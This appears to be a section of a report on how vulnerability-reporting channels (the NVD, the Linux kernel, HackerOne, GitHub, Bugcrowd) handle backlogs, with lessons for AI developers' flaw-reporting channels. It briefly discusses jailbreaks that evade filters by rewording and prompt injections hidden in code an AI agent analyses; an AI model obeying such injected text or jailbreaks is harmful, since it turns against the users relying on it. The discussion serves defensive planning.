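Companies use the NVD to find out which of their programs need patching, mostly with automated tools that match product names. As Energy Central explains, these tools can't find a record that has no machine-readable product name. A company could be running a vulnerable program and receive no alert, even if the vendor had published a patch and the company's engineers had time to install it. The shortage of analysts at NIST therefore delayed repairs at companies that relied on the NVD.

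The most urgent records did better. CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, and civilian federal agencies have two weeks to fix anything on it. NIST put these first, but the Office of Inspector General found that 34% of the 226 it examined took longer to analyze than one weekday, the office's own standard. A delay of a few days is still much better than no analysis. The priority rule seems to have worked reasonably well for urgent records, at the expense of ordinary ones.

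CISA started its own analysis programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. Its analysts supply severity scores, weakness types, references and advice on priority. They also listed affected products until December 2024, but stopped partly because the work took so long. NIST is now the only federal source of those lists, which are the data that automated tools depend on most.

NIST and CISA didn't coordinate, and by the end of 2025 they had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of analysis, at a cost to NIST of about $200,000. That is small next to a budget of around $7.6 million in 2023, so ending the duplication would not have cleared the backlog. NIST could have gained more by using CISA's results earlier, but its software could not show who had done the work, and NIST was unwilling to publish CISA's analysis as its own. The final system update came only in March 2025.

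NIST now relies mostly on severity scores from the organisations that submit the records. By August 2025, nearly 80% of those organisations provided one. Vendors know their own products best, but they have a reason to play down a vulnerability. NIST officials raised this concern with the Inspector General's staff but gave no evidence of biased scores.

Independent reviewers can also score the same vulnerability differently. Three government specialists scored a sample of 69 vulnerabilities, with two of them judging each one, and the two agreed on every component of the score in only 8 cases. This was a strict test, because two people can differ on a component and still reach a similar total. Still, the result suggests that a second opinion on severity may be worth less than the time it takes. AI developers rate jailbreaks on newer scales, and their reviewers have no obvious reason to agree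 more often.

Many users also lost confidence in the database. In a survey of cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter about the backlog, 75% of respondents said they relied on it less than before, though 80% thought it still provided unique information. The respondents had already complained, so other users may be more satisfied.

### How much of the backlog was a staffing problem

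NIST's lawyers objected to the Inspector General's findings, partly because the backlog coincided with a surge in vulnerabilities "generated with the rise of AI", but the staffing explanation is much stronger for early 2024. Output fell to almost nothing within weeks of the contract lapse, which a surge in arrivals could not have caused. At about 2,950 new records a month, three and a half months without analysts would produce a backlog of just over 10,000, most of the 13,000 waiting in June.

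The cause is less clear for 2025. A full team processing 5,300 records a month could handle about 64,000 a year, more than the roughly 49,000 that arrived. At that rate, NIST might have kept up if all its analysts had stayed on enrichment. But no team had processed that many records in a month, so the estimate may be too high.

By late 2026, staffing near the old level could not have been enough. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000, or about 9,500 a month. That is nearly 1.8 times what the Inspector General's staff thought a full team could handle. In May they had projected only that the year's total would exceed 60,000. First-quarter submissions were just a third higher than a year earlier, so most of the increase came after NIST had narrowed its work.

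In August, NIST issued a 30-question request for public ideas on automating the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Better tools may be the only affordable way to process this many records, but the earlier trouble importing CISA's data shows that new tools can take a long time to arrive.

The training delay is probably the part of this case that applies most directly to AI channels. Between June and mid-November 2024, while new analysts were learning the job, the backlog grew by nearly 7,000. A developer that starts hiring reviewers when its queue is already growing will probably see it keep growing for some months, especially if experienced reviewers have to stop reviewing reports to train the new ones.

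### The Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, handle security reports in two stages. A small group of security officers checks the reports sent to a private mailing list and forwards them to the maintainers of the affected part, such as networking or a device driver. The maintainers then write a fix or review someone else's.

The private list used to receive two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to figures from longtime kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau, reported by Tom's Hardware. That is a 12- to 35-fold increase in two years. Most of the reports were sound, so stricter validity checks would not have removed most of the load.

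Duplicates were a large part of the problem. In April Kroah-Hartman (2026), who has belonged to the kernel's security team since 2005, wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue even within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or telling senders that the issue had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

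The Linux kernel's developers responded by changing what they ask of reporters. *Security bugs*, in the kernel's documentation, warns that the team won't process a report that doesn't state the affected versions, because many reports describe bugs already fixed. Reporters must supply a way to reproduce the problem, and the developers strongly encourage them to include a tested fix. Even a wrong fix can save repair time by helping the maintainer understand the bug. In *Documentation*, Kroah-Hartman also approved a change by Tarreau under which maintainers may ignore AI-assisted reports that nobody has checked by hand.

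Other changes moved work from the security team to maintainers. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, argued that most findings from automated tools should go to maintainers as ordinary bugs, and drafted a definition of a security bug to help reporters tell the difference. In a related patch, Tarreau suggested copying in the security team only when a report goes to a small number of maintainers, in case one of them is on holiday or the message lands in a spam folder. The security team receives less email, but maintainers have to do more of the sorting.

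The new rules also treat bugs found with AI as public knowledge. Several researchers often find the same bug on the same day, so the developers reason that an attacker with the same tools could find it too. Public reports let people see what others have already sent in. Attackers can also use these reports to learn where to look, so under the proposed wording, reporters should not post a working reproducer publicly.

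Repair was already under strain. According to Netdev's announcement of the conference talk *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), the networking maintainers were "taking the brunt" of the new reports. Kroah-Hartman's slides of the same title (2026) list funding for a full-time developer to help the security team, which adds capacity instead of moving the work.

Maintainers also deleted some code that few people still used, which spared them from fixing its bugs one at a time. Earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete kind of digital telephone line. According to TechSpot (2026), this code had contained dozens of vulnerabilities.

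Volume is a more convincing cause here than at the NVD, since reports increased more than tenfold and there is no sign that the kernel lost staff. But its developers made several rule changes within weeks of each other and haven't published response times from before and after, so it isn't possible to say how much any one change helped.

### When most reports are valid

A higher validity rate is good for users, but it means each report takes more time on average to handle. Suppose the same people do both triage and repair, as at curl and many other small projects. Judging a report takes them an hour, and fixing a real flaw takes another eight. The table shows what they can do in 40 hours a week.

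| Validity rate | Average hours per report | Reports handled a week | Flaws fixed a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 29 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 3 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 7 | 6 | 4.3 |

When 75% of reports are valid, the team fixes three times as many flaws as when 5% are valid, but it can handle only a fifth as many reports. If 13 reports arrive each week, the team keeps up when 25% are valid but falls behind by 7 reports a week when 75% are.

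AI has made finding vulnerabilities cheap enough for this to happen quickly. Kroah-Hartman describes an unnamed person who spent $10,000 running AI models on 200 targets for three days and got 108 verified critical findings, at about $93 each. This is a single anecdote, and the slide doesn't explain how the findings were verified. At eight hours per fix, the repairs would take one engineer more than five months of full-time work. Outside checks like those on Anthropic's findings save maintainers triage work but leave them with most of the repairs.

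AI can also write fixes, but someone has to check them. Kroah-Hartman's slides give even the best models an error rate of a quarter, without separating wrong findings from wrong fixes. If a quarter of AI-written fixes are wrong, and an engineer needs two hours to check one and eight to replace a bad one, the average repair takes four hours instead of eight. If half are wrong, it takes six hours.

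These savings depend on the engineer catching the bad fixes. If 25 in every 100 are wrong and she misses 5 of them, she closes 5 reports of vulnerabilities that are still there. This may be worse than leaving the reports in the queue, because users will believe the update has protected them. The security researcher Tyler Reguly, quoted by Poireault, thinks AI-driven repair may suit test environments but would not yet trust it with critical systems.

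### Which AI flaws engineers can repair quickly

A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines and rerunning the test that reproduced the flaw. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so there is usually no faulty line to correct. The developer can change the model itself, its standing instructions, the filters that screen requests and answers, or the product around the model.

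| Repair | Flaws it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Change the product | An agent that can send email without asking the user; a wrongly connected filter | Users may lose a feature or have to approve more actions |
| Change a filter | Requests or answers that are recognisably dangerous, such as weapon instructions | Blocks some harmless requests; attackers can reword |
| Change the instructions | Tone, or advice on subjects the product isn't meant to cover | The model may not follow them |
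| Retrain the model | Habits that appear across many subjects, such as flattery or inventing facts | Slow, and may change other behaviour |

Product changes can be the quickest repairs and can resolve many reports at once. For example, correcting how the filter was connected to the model at the DEF CON contest would have dealt with many of the jailbreak reports. In an emergency, the developer can withdraw a product, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. That protects users immediately but takes the product away from everyone who was using it properly.

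A filter works well when someone could recognise the danger from the text alone. Engineers can give it examples of a new jailbreak and deploy it without changing the model. Most of the delay comes from testing it on harmless requests. If a product receives 10 million requests a day and a new filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it will block about 10,000 legitimate requests daily. A narrow filter blocks fewer legitimate requests but is easier to evade by rewording.

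Filters are much less effective against a model that invents court cases, because the false citations look like real ones. The developer could connect the product to a legal database and check each citation, but that would fix only one kind of invention. Harmful mental-health advice is even harder to filter, because each message in a long conversation may look reasonable by itself, and the harm may depend on the state of the person reading it. The developer will probably have to retrain the model to change how it responds in such conversations.

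One round of retraining can address many flaws together, unlike the repair queue in the earlier example, where engineers fixed three flaws a day. Adding a fiftieth flaw to a round may therefore take little extra work, but a single urgent flaw may have to wait for the next round. If a developer updates its model every twelve weeks, a flaw confirmed at a random time waits six weeks on average before training begins, and the new version then needs testing. Hiring more engineers may not shorten that wait much. A developer can use a filter in the meantime, but this means repairing the same flaw twice.

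It also takes longer to confirm that a repair worked. A fixed software bug stops happening, while retraining may only reduce how often a model fails. To show that a failure rate has fallen from 5% to 1%, a reviewer needs about as many runs as it took to confirm the flaw, and has to repeat them with different wordings. She must also check that the model hasn't started refusing reasonable requests. If the same specialists also judge new reports, each repair takes time away from triage.

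This difference in repairs helps explain why Google disagrees with Barton-Cooper and Gleave about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. A filter can probably block a whole class of jailbreaks on a narrow subject such as biological weapons. It is less likely to block a technique that makes a model ignore its rules on every subject, because the harmful answers have little in common.

Repair capacity can affect which reports a developer accepts. For example, OpenAI's demand for discrete remediation steps favours problems that engineers can solve by changing a product or filter. This keeps the repair queue manageable, but flaws that need retraining may never reach the people who plan the next round of training.

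## Signs that a channel is close to saturation

Training new reviewers can take months, so a team needs to notice a growing backlog long before its answers are late. The table lists eight indicators that may help it do so. N is the number of reports awaiting a verdict, and μ is again the number the team can judge per day.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
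| Backlog in days of work | N/μ | How long a new report will wait | Treats all reports as equally hard |
| Arrivals over closures | Reports received divided by reports closed in the same weeks | Whether the backlog is growing | Stays near 1 until the channel is saturated |
| Age of the oldest reports | Days since they arrived | Reports that reviewers keep passing over | One hard case can distort it |
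| Time to first human reply | Median and 90th percentile, leaving out automatic messages | A neglected inbox | A reply is not a verdict |
| Validity rate | Valid reports divided by judged reports | Time lost on worthless reports | Depends on how strictly staff judge |
| Duplicate rate | Duplicates divided by judged reports | Slow repairs, or many people using the same tools | Staff may not recognise a reworded duplicate |
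| Reopened or appealed decisions | Share of closed reports that staff reopen or reporters contest | Hasty rejections | Many reporters never appeal |
| Publication after no reply | Number of reporters who go public after hearing nothing | Reporters who have lost patience | Comes weeks or months late |

Staff can calculate the first seven from an ordinary log of reports. For the last, they also have to watch what people publish elsewhere.

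### Backlog, closures and age

If reviewers work in order of arrival, N/μ is the time a new report will wait. With 20 reports waiting and 10 judged a day, that is two days. According to *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues*, call centres commonly give callers such predictions.

Some reports take far longer to judge than others, so a better version of the indicator divides the total estimated hours for all waiting reports by the hours reviewers have each day. This requires someone to glance at each report when it arrives and estimate how long it will take to judge.

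The ratio of arrivals to closures is a weak warning sign because it stays near 1 until the channel is saturated. For a team that can judge 10 reports a day, the ratio is about 1 whether an average of 8 or 9.9 arrive each day, but the average delay is twenty times longer at 9.9. To tell these cases apart, a manager needs to know how many reports the team could judge if it always had work, which requires a record of reviewers' hours. Closures can also rise without anyone judging the reports, as when NIST moved old records out of its official queue.

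The median age of open reports can fall at the start of a surge because the new reports are young. If 100 reports with a median age of 20 days are waiting and 150 more arrive today, the median drops to zero. Counting reports older than a fixed limit avoids this problem.

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) requires US civilian agencies to accept vulnerability reports and to send CISA ten figures about them every quarter. These include the median age of confirmed vulnerabilities that are still open and the number older than 90 days. None of the ten figures counts all reports awaiting a verdict, so an agency could comply without revealing a recent triage backlog.

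CISA asks agencies to set target times but does not enforce deadlines for repairs. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) explains that deadlines might lead staff to fix an old, minor vulnerability before a new, critical one, or to rush a fix. Rewarding reviewers for lowering the age of the oldest report could create the same problem in triage.

### Forecasting a missed target

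Suppose a team promises a verdict within T days. New reports will miss the target once the backlog exceeds μT, the number the team can judge in that time. If λ reports arrive per day and λ is larger than μ, the backlog grows by λ − μ a day, so:

days until breach = (μT − N)/(λ − μ)

If a team judges 10 reports a day, has 20 waiting and has a 5-day target, its backlog can grow by 30, to 50, before waits exceed the target. When 13 reports arrive a day, the backlog grows by 3 a day, so this takes 10 days. The table shows this team from the day arrivals rise from 10 to 13. It treats reports as a steady flow and assumes that reviewers take the oldest first. Waits and ages are in days.

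| Day | Reports waiting | Wait facing a new report | Age of the oldest report | Average wait over the past 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 35 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 65 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

A report that arrives on day 10 is answered on day 15, just within the target. The 65 reports waiting by then all arrived later and will miss the target unless the team adds capacity or changes the order in which it answers them. A manager who looked only at the 90-day average would have seen it rise from 2 days to 2.2.

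Small errors in estimated capacity change the forecast a lot. If the team can judge only 9 reports a day, the breach comes in about 6 days, and at 11 a day it takes more than 17. When arrivals are below capacity, the formula doesn't apply, but random variation can still make some answers late. Ten days' notice is enough to borrow staff or pause intake, but not to train a reviewer.

Forecasts can use recent delays instead of the length of the queue. *Real-Time Prediction of Delay Distribution in Service Systems using Mixture Density Networks* (2019) describes predictors based on how long the last customer served waited, or on how long the customer at the head of the line has waited so far. In a triage queue, the wait at the head of the line is the age of the oldest report. This method works without knowing the team's capacity, but it reacts slowly when a queue is growing. On day 10 in the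 table, the oldest report has waited 3.8 days, while a new one will wait 5.

### What a valid finding costs

The review time per valid finding is the time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid. If each report takes an hour to judge, a valid finding takes 20 hours of review when 5% of reports are valid and 4 hours when 25% are. A fall in this share can therefore use up a team's hours even if the number of flaws the team confirms stays the same.

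Valid reports often take longer to review than invalid ones, which narrows the relative gap in review time per valid finding between low and high validity rates. If a valid report takes three hours and an invalid one takes half an hour, reviewers spend 12.5 hours per valid finding when 5% of reports are valid and 4.5 hours when 25% are. If half of the valid reports are duplicates, the review time per new flaw is double these figures.

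An estimate of one hour per report may be too low. An engineer at the software company Splunk writes that triage by hand could take two or three hours, or five or six for a complex case. Convincing fakes can take even longer. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, from the security company Sophos, describes engineers spending part of a weekend trying to reproduce a problem that turned out to be entirely fabricated.

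Few organisations publish the numbers needed to calculate a validity rate. Sophos does, and CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) gives them for a reporting platform that CISA runs for federal agencies with Bugcrowd's help. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a third set, based on 9,942 reports that companies and reporters had made public on HackerOne.

| Source | Reports | Valid or paid | Share | Review hours per finding, at one hour a report |
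|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, to the end of 2022 | 4,091 unique submissions | 1,330 valid | 33% | 3.1 |
| Sophos, since December 2017 | 7,091 submissions | 1,343 paid | 19% | 5.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 9,942 public reports | 8,542 valid | 86% | 1.2 |

The 86% is almost certainly far above the true rate on HackerOne, because the sample leaves out reports that stayed private, and people have more reason to publish a success than a rejection. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) finds that most reports to Google don't lead to a product bug. Sophos counts payments, while CISA leaves duplicates out of the total, so their rates aren't directly comparable either. A channel's validity rate is more useful for tracking its own changes over time than for comparing it with other channels.

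The measured validity rate can also change because the judging changes. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of similar reports with different verdicts and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to get the better outcome. Experienced reporters may have supplied better evidence that a comparison of the texts missed. But if reviewers favour familiar names, an influx of newcomers will lower the rate even when their reports are just as good.

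A team that uses a language model to label reports could get a very misleading validity rate. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort reports, it accepted 91% of the valid ones and about 72% of the invalid ones. At those rates, it would accept about 760 of 1,000 reports if 200 were valid, so the validity rate would appear to be 76% instead of 20%.

### Response times that improve while reports wait

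Average closing time includes only closed reports, so it can stay low while hard reports sit unopened. Suppose two teams each receive ten reports, eight quick to reject and two hard to reproduce. Both teams close each of the eight in one day. The first team closes each of the hard ones in 16 days, so its average is 4 days. The second never opens the hard ones, so its average is 1 day, even two months later.

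To correct for this, a team can track all the reports that arrived in a given period and publish the share that had a verdict after 10 days, 30 days and so on. Both teams would score 80% at 10 days. At 30 days, the first would score 100% and the second still 80%.

Open cases could greatly change the average repair time for CISA's platform. By the end of 2022, agencies had fixed 1,119 of the 1,330 valid vulnerabilities, in 38 days on average. That average excludes the other 211, which were still open. If agencies eventually fixed those after an average of 200 days, the overall average would be 64 days.

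*SPACE*, the software company GitLab's list of engineering measures, rates the time taken to review and merge a proposed code change "Okay" but marks the median age of changes still open for "Attention". The same split could easily occur in the triage of security reports. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells staff to handle the most severe new reports first, then close duplicates and invalid reports, and then work through the rest from the oldest. That order makes sense, but on a busy day the quick closures lower the average handling time while ordinary valid reports wait.

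A channel can reply to a report quickly and still take a long time to reach a verdict. HackerOne records a first response when a member of the company's team comments on a report or changes its status or severity. It ignores most automatic messages, but counts those that a company sends with its own software through an access token. A human reply doesn't prove much either, since "we are looking into this" takes a few seconds to write. The time to a verdict is harder to game, but HackerOne pauses its timers when staff ask for more information, so an overloaded reviewer could gain time by asking a needless question.

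Transfers of reports between teams, which OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* allows, can also hide delay. OpenAI doesn't say how it measures delay when a report is transferred. If each team started its own clock, a two-week wait could be recorded as two one-week waits.

Hasty rejection can make every measure of speed look good. If the team that receives 13 reports a day judged 10 properly and rejected the other 3 at a glance, it would meet its target and its backlog would stop growing. But if a quarter of the reports were valid, it would wrongly dismiss about 75 real flaws in 100 days. HackerOne's timing figures wouldn't show this even if staff later reopened the reports, because a report's figures stay fixed once it has been closed. A more reliable check is to have a second reviewer judge a random sample of rejected reports.

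### Duplicates, appeals and publication

A rising duplicate rate may mean that repairs are slow or that many people are using the same tools. Munro (2026) complains in *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs* of tools that produce a thousand reports of one weakness in how a website checks its input. If staff count these as separate valid findings, the validity rate rises even though the channel is filling with repeats.

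Appeals are common even in ordinary conditions. In Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's verdict, usually over whether a vulnerability counted, how severe it was, or whether it was a duplicate. Eight thought that staff had misunderstood reports, and two of those blamed careless reading. A team should therefore compare its appeal rate with its own past rate. The share of appeals that succeed is more informative, because reporters can contest correct decisions too.

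When a reporter gets no reply and publishes the flaw, it is strong evidence that the channel failed them, but it comes late. CISA notes that many security researchers consider it acceptable to publish 45 to 90 days after first contact, so a team that stopped reading its inbox today might see no consequences for two months. Some reporters never publish. Munro warns that they may instead sell the finding to people who supply criminals. Others stop reporting. Sophos advises companies to watch whether researchers come back, which could reveal some of these losses.

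### Telling a surge from chance

If reports arrive independently at an average of 20 a week, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of the mean). A week with 30 reports is about 2.2 standard deviations above average. The chance of 30 or more in any given week is about 2.2%, so a team that checks every week should expect about one such week a year even if the average hasn't changed. Two in a row would happen by chance about once in 40 years.

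A smaller rise takes longer to confirm. If the rate goes up to 25 a week, the first week's count is 1.1 standard deviations above the old average. After four weeks the team has received 100 reports instead of 80, which is again 2.2 standard deviations above average.

These figures assume that reports arrive independently, but they often arrive in clusters. A maintainer quoted in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) described four or five people reporting the same bug at the same time. If all reports came in groups of five, the weekly standard deviation would be 10 instead of 4.5, and about one week in five would have 30 or more reports. A team can check for clustering by dividing the variance of its past weekly counts by their mean. The result should be close to 1 if reports arrive independently, and is 5 in this example. Grouping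 obvious duplicates before counting reduces this clustering.

Some surges are large enough to recognize without a statistical test. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Quadrupling from a baseline of 20 submissions a week would put a channel 13 standard deviations above its mean.

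Whether a surge matters depends on the team's capacity. A team that can judge 40 reports a week can handle 30, but a team that can judge 21 will build up a backlog if its weekly average rises from 20 to 22. That rise would take months to distinguish from chance, so a team close to capacity should watch its backlog as well as the number of reports arriving.

### What public data exist

HackerOne publishes more about response times than any AI developer does. Its standards allow at most five business days for a first response and ten for triage. It may stop a programme from receiving new reports until staff have dealt with the late ones, which reduces the number of incoming reports even if people are finding just as many flaws.

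Public figures on response times are coarse. According to HackerOne's *Response Target Indicators*, a programme's page can show three-month averages for first response, payment and resolution, but the company chooses which to display. The page also shows the share of reports from the past 90 days that met the standards, with a green mark for 75% or more. If reports arrive steadily, a programme could miss the standards on every report for two weeks and still keep its green mark, with a score of 84%.

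An older HackerOne page gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of response times across the platform, and puts the typical first response at about 24 hours. These figures cover only resolved reports, so they leave out the ones still waiting. HackerOne also offers its customers charts comparing their submissions and response times with benchmarks, which suggests that much better data exist than the public can see.

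The longest detailed public records of security reports come from two web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022, and includes a public release of the cleaned data. Critical vulnerabilities in Chromium took an average of 28 days to fix, and low-severity ones took 114. In Firefox, the averages were 24 and 183 days.

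The browser records also show that the duplicate rate is a poor guide to volume. Chromium's valid reports rose from 1,222 in 2011 to 3,149 in 2019, while their duplicate share fell from 19% to 13%. Firefox's reports fell from 837 in 2017 to 294 in 2021, and its duplicate share also fell, from 29% to 9%. More than half of Chromium's 2019 reports came from inside Google, which may explain part of the difference between the two browsers.

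Chromium's tracker records when each report opened and closed and when its status changed. Someone could use these times to count the valid reports open on any date and check whether repairs slowed afterwards. But Atefi and colleagues' data leave out invalid reports, so they are not enough to reconstruct the whole triage load.

### Do the indicators predict later delays?

The closest published test concerns pull requests, which are proposed code changes. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 large open-source projects on GitHub. It used information available when each pull request was submitted to predict whether a maintainer would first respond within a day, within a week or later. This information included the project's backlog, the number of active maintainers and their median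 response time over the previous three months.

Khatoonabadi and colleagues' best model scored 0.64 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the project-wide measures was among the five most useful predictors. The day of the week, the number of code commits in the request, the length of its description and the contributor's record all mattered more. The researchers had expected past response times to be a strong predictor. Those times did become important when they trained a model on some projects and applied it to others.

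This is a reason to be cautious about the indicators, but it doesn't show that they fail. Khatoonabadi and colleagues were predicting which pull requests would wait longest, and a backlog that affects every request in the same week can't explain differences among them. They also dropped the number of recent submissions from the model because it was closely correlated with the number of active maintainers, so they didn't test the effect of recent submissions separately. Maintainers can also ignore a pull request they don't want, whereas a safety team should judge every credible report.

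No published study appears to have tested these indicators on an AI reporting channel. To do so, researchers would need each report's arrival time, the times of human replies and status changes, the hours it took, the verdict, any link to a duplicate, and any appeal or publication. The data would have to include reports that nobody judged, the hours reviewers had available, and the dates when the channel closed or changed its rules. A developer could release all this without revealing the content of any report.

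The researchers could then calculate each indicator as it stood on a given day and check how well it predicted the share of the next month's reports that missed the target. A fair test would compare each indicator with the simplest forecast, that next month will be like this one. The researchers would need records from several developers, because one channel may have only two or three surges in as many years. They would also need to know when staff acted on a warning. If a manager sees a breach coming and brings in more reviewers, the breach may never happen, and a useful forecast will look like a false alarm.

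## Ways to reduce the load, and what they cost

A team with a growing backlog can hire reviewers, but new staff take months to train. Most bounty operators have instead tried to cut the number of reports that reach a reviewer. They ask for more evidence, limit who can submit and how often, charge deposits, ban repeat offenders, or screen reports with software first. These measures all save reviewers' time but also stop some valid reports.

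### Required demonstrations

The code-hosting platform GitHub tightened its bug bounty rules in May 2026 after a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. GitHub's *Raising the bar* requires a working proof of concept that carries out the attack instead of describing it. Reporters may use AI but must check its output before submitting. If a minor finding leads GitHub to change its code or documentation, the reporter now gets company merchandise instead of money.

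Requiring a demonstration of the flaw moves work from the reviewer to the finder. That is reasonable when the finder is a professional, especially now that AI can write much of the demonstration script. But the requirement also keeps out people who notice a problem but lack the skill to exploit it, and people who could prove it only by doing harm.

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, had this second problem. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) recounts that GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and that reviewers closed the reports as "informative", a label for reports that are acknowledged but earn no payment. The reviewers wanted proof of exploitation, which GitGuardian could have supplied only by carrying out an attack. This is GitGuardian's account, and the reviewers may have had other reasons. Still, the owner of a key can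 usually check legally and within minutes whether it works, so the reviewers seem to have asked the wrong party for evidence.

AI flaws raise the same difficulty. Someone who gets what look like instructions for making a nerve agent can't safely test whether they work. A user who receives dangerous medical advice can show the conversation but has no attack to demonstrate.

GitHub also excludes some AI flaws altogether. If a prompt injection is hidden in code that a user asked an AI tool to analyse, GitHub holds the user responsible for trusting the code. OpenAI pays for reports of injections that work at least half the time. GitHub's exclusion removes a common kind of report from the queue, but people use AI agents so that they don't have to read everything themselves, and they lose much of that benefit if they have to check every file for hidden instructions.

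### Track records, caps and invitations

Volunteers triage vulnerability reports for Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers. Between 15 December and 15 January, they received over 30 reports, more than they could handle. Node.js therefore restricted submissions to people with a Signal of at least 1.0, a score that HackerOne calculates from a reporter's past results (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026).

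According to Zheng and colleagues, HackerOne gives 7 reputation points for a valid report and 0 for an "informative" one, and deducts 5 for one that is "not applicable" and 10 for spam. If Signal is the average number of points per report, a person whose rejected reports were all "not applicable" needs half of their reports to be valid to reach 1.0. If the rejected reports were all "informative", one valid report in seven is enough. So the label a reviewer gives a rejected report can determine whether its sender may submit another.

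At first, newcomers could still send Node.js a limited number of reports. On 19 February 2026, the team stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new researchers with no Signal score and told them to use Slack, a chat service, to contact the people who manage security releases. A newcomer with a serious finding can still reach the team, but has to join the chat and message a stranger. In June 2026, Node.js' *Security Reporting* still directed people with low scores to Slack.

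The Node.js team hasn't published how many people used Slack or what they reported. Even a clear fall in reports would be hard to interpret, because the project also stopped paying for reports. According to Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties*, the donation-funded scheme that paid for its rewards had paused.

GitHub's rule is easier on newcomers. *Next chapter* (2026) says that people below GitHub's Signal threshold can make up to four initial submissions. It also describes a permanent invitation-only programme with faster responses and higher rewards, and a new public scale for reports made from 27 July 2026.

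| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for an invitation from GitHub by reporting one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. A newcomer who finds a critical vulnerability can qualify with a single report, but normally earns a third or less of what an invited researcher would get for it. The lower public rates also make mass submission less profitable. If one report in fifty describes a real low-severity flaw, the sender can expect to earn an average of $5 a report. However, as in any priority queue, faster responses for invited researchers mean longer waits for everyone else unless GitHub adds reviewers.

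A submission cap barely affects a newcomer with one serious finding. Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain software, lets newly registered researchers send one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment, according to Oyama and colleagues. This stops one person from flooding the platform, but it doesn't limit the total when many people each send one report. It also gives people a reason to open extra accounts, and Immunefi bans all the accounts of anyone who does.

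Scores and invitations suit bounty hunters, who send reports for years. A chatbot user may find only one serious flaw in their life and would have no score when they report it.

### Deposits and bans

Cantina, another platform for blockchain security, requires a deposit for some of its bounties. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gave $100 as an example. By July 2026 Cantina was using $10, though the amount varied by programme. According to Oyama and colleagues, Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam or low-effort AI output, and refunds it if the reporter made an honest mistake. Cantina asked for no deposit on its own bounty, which has since moved to the site Clarion.

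A deposit makes reporters bear some of the cost of their false reports. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen argues that deposits were unnecessary when people wrote reports by hand, because finding a possible attack took more work than checking it. He thinks even a $100 deposit would make a huge difference.

A person who pastes a chatbot's answers into curl's form and earns $500 for one report in fifty makes an average of $10 per report. Losing a $100 deposit on each of the others would turn that into a loss of about $88 per report, while a $10 deposit would still leave him a profit of 20 cents per report. A careful researcher who is right nine times in ten would lose an average of $10 per report to a $100 deposit, even without refunds for honest mistakes, which is little compared with a $2,500 reward.

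Someone who expects no reward for a report can only lose money by paying a deposit. A parent who wants to report what a chatbot told their child, for example, may not even have an account to pay it from. Refunding deposits for honest mistakes reduces the risk of losing money, but someone has to decide which mistakes were honest, and disputes over those decisions also take up staff time.

Bans reduce the load only after the team has read some bad reports. Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts for "submission farming", the mass submission of low-effort reports in the hope that some will pay. It considers reinstatement only after a formal appeal and an identity check. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* also describes a 30-day suspension and an identity check after ten invalid reports in a row.

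The ten-report rule separates careful reporters from careless ones fairly well. A reporter whose reports are valid a third of the time has about a 2% chance that the next ten will all be invalid. If only 5% of their reports are valid, the chance is 60%. The rule doesn't affect first-time reporters, but each new account can use up ten reviews before it is suspended. Bugcrowd has also announced submission throttling, CAPTCHA tests and mandatory identity verification. Identity verification makes it harder for a suspended reporter to return under another name, but it may deter a company's employee who wants to report a flaw anonymously.

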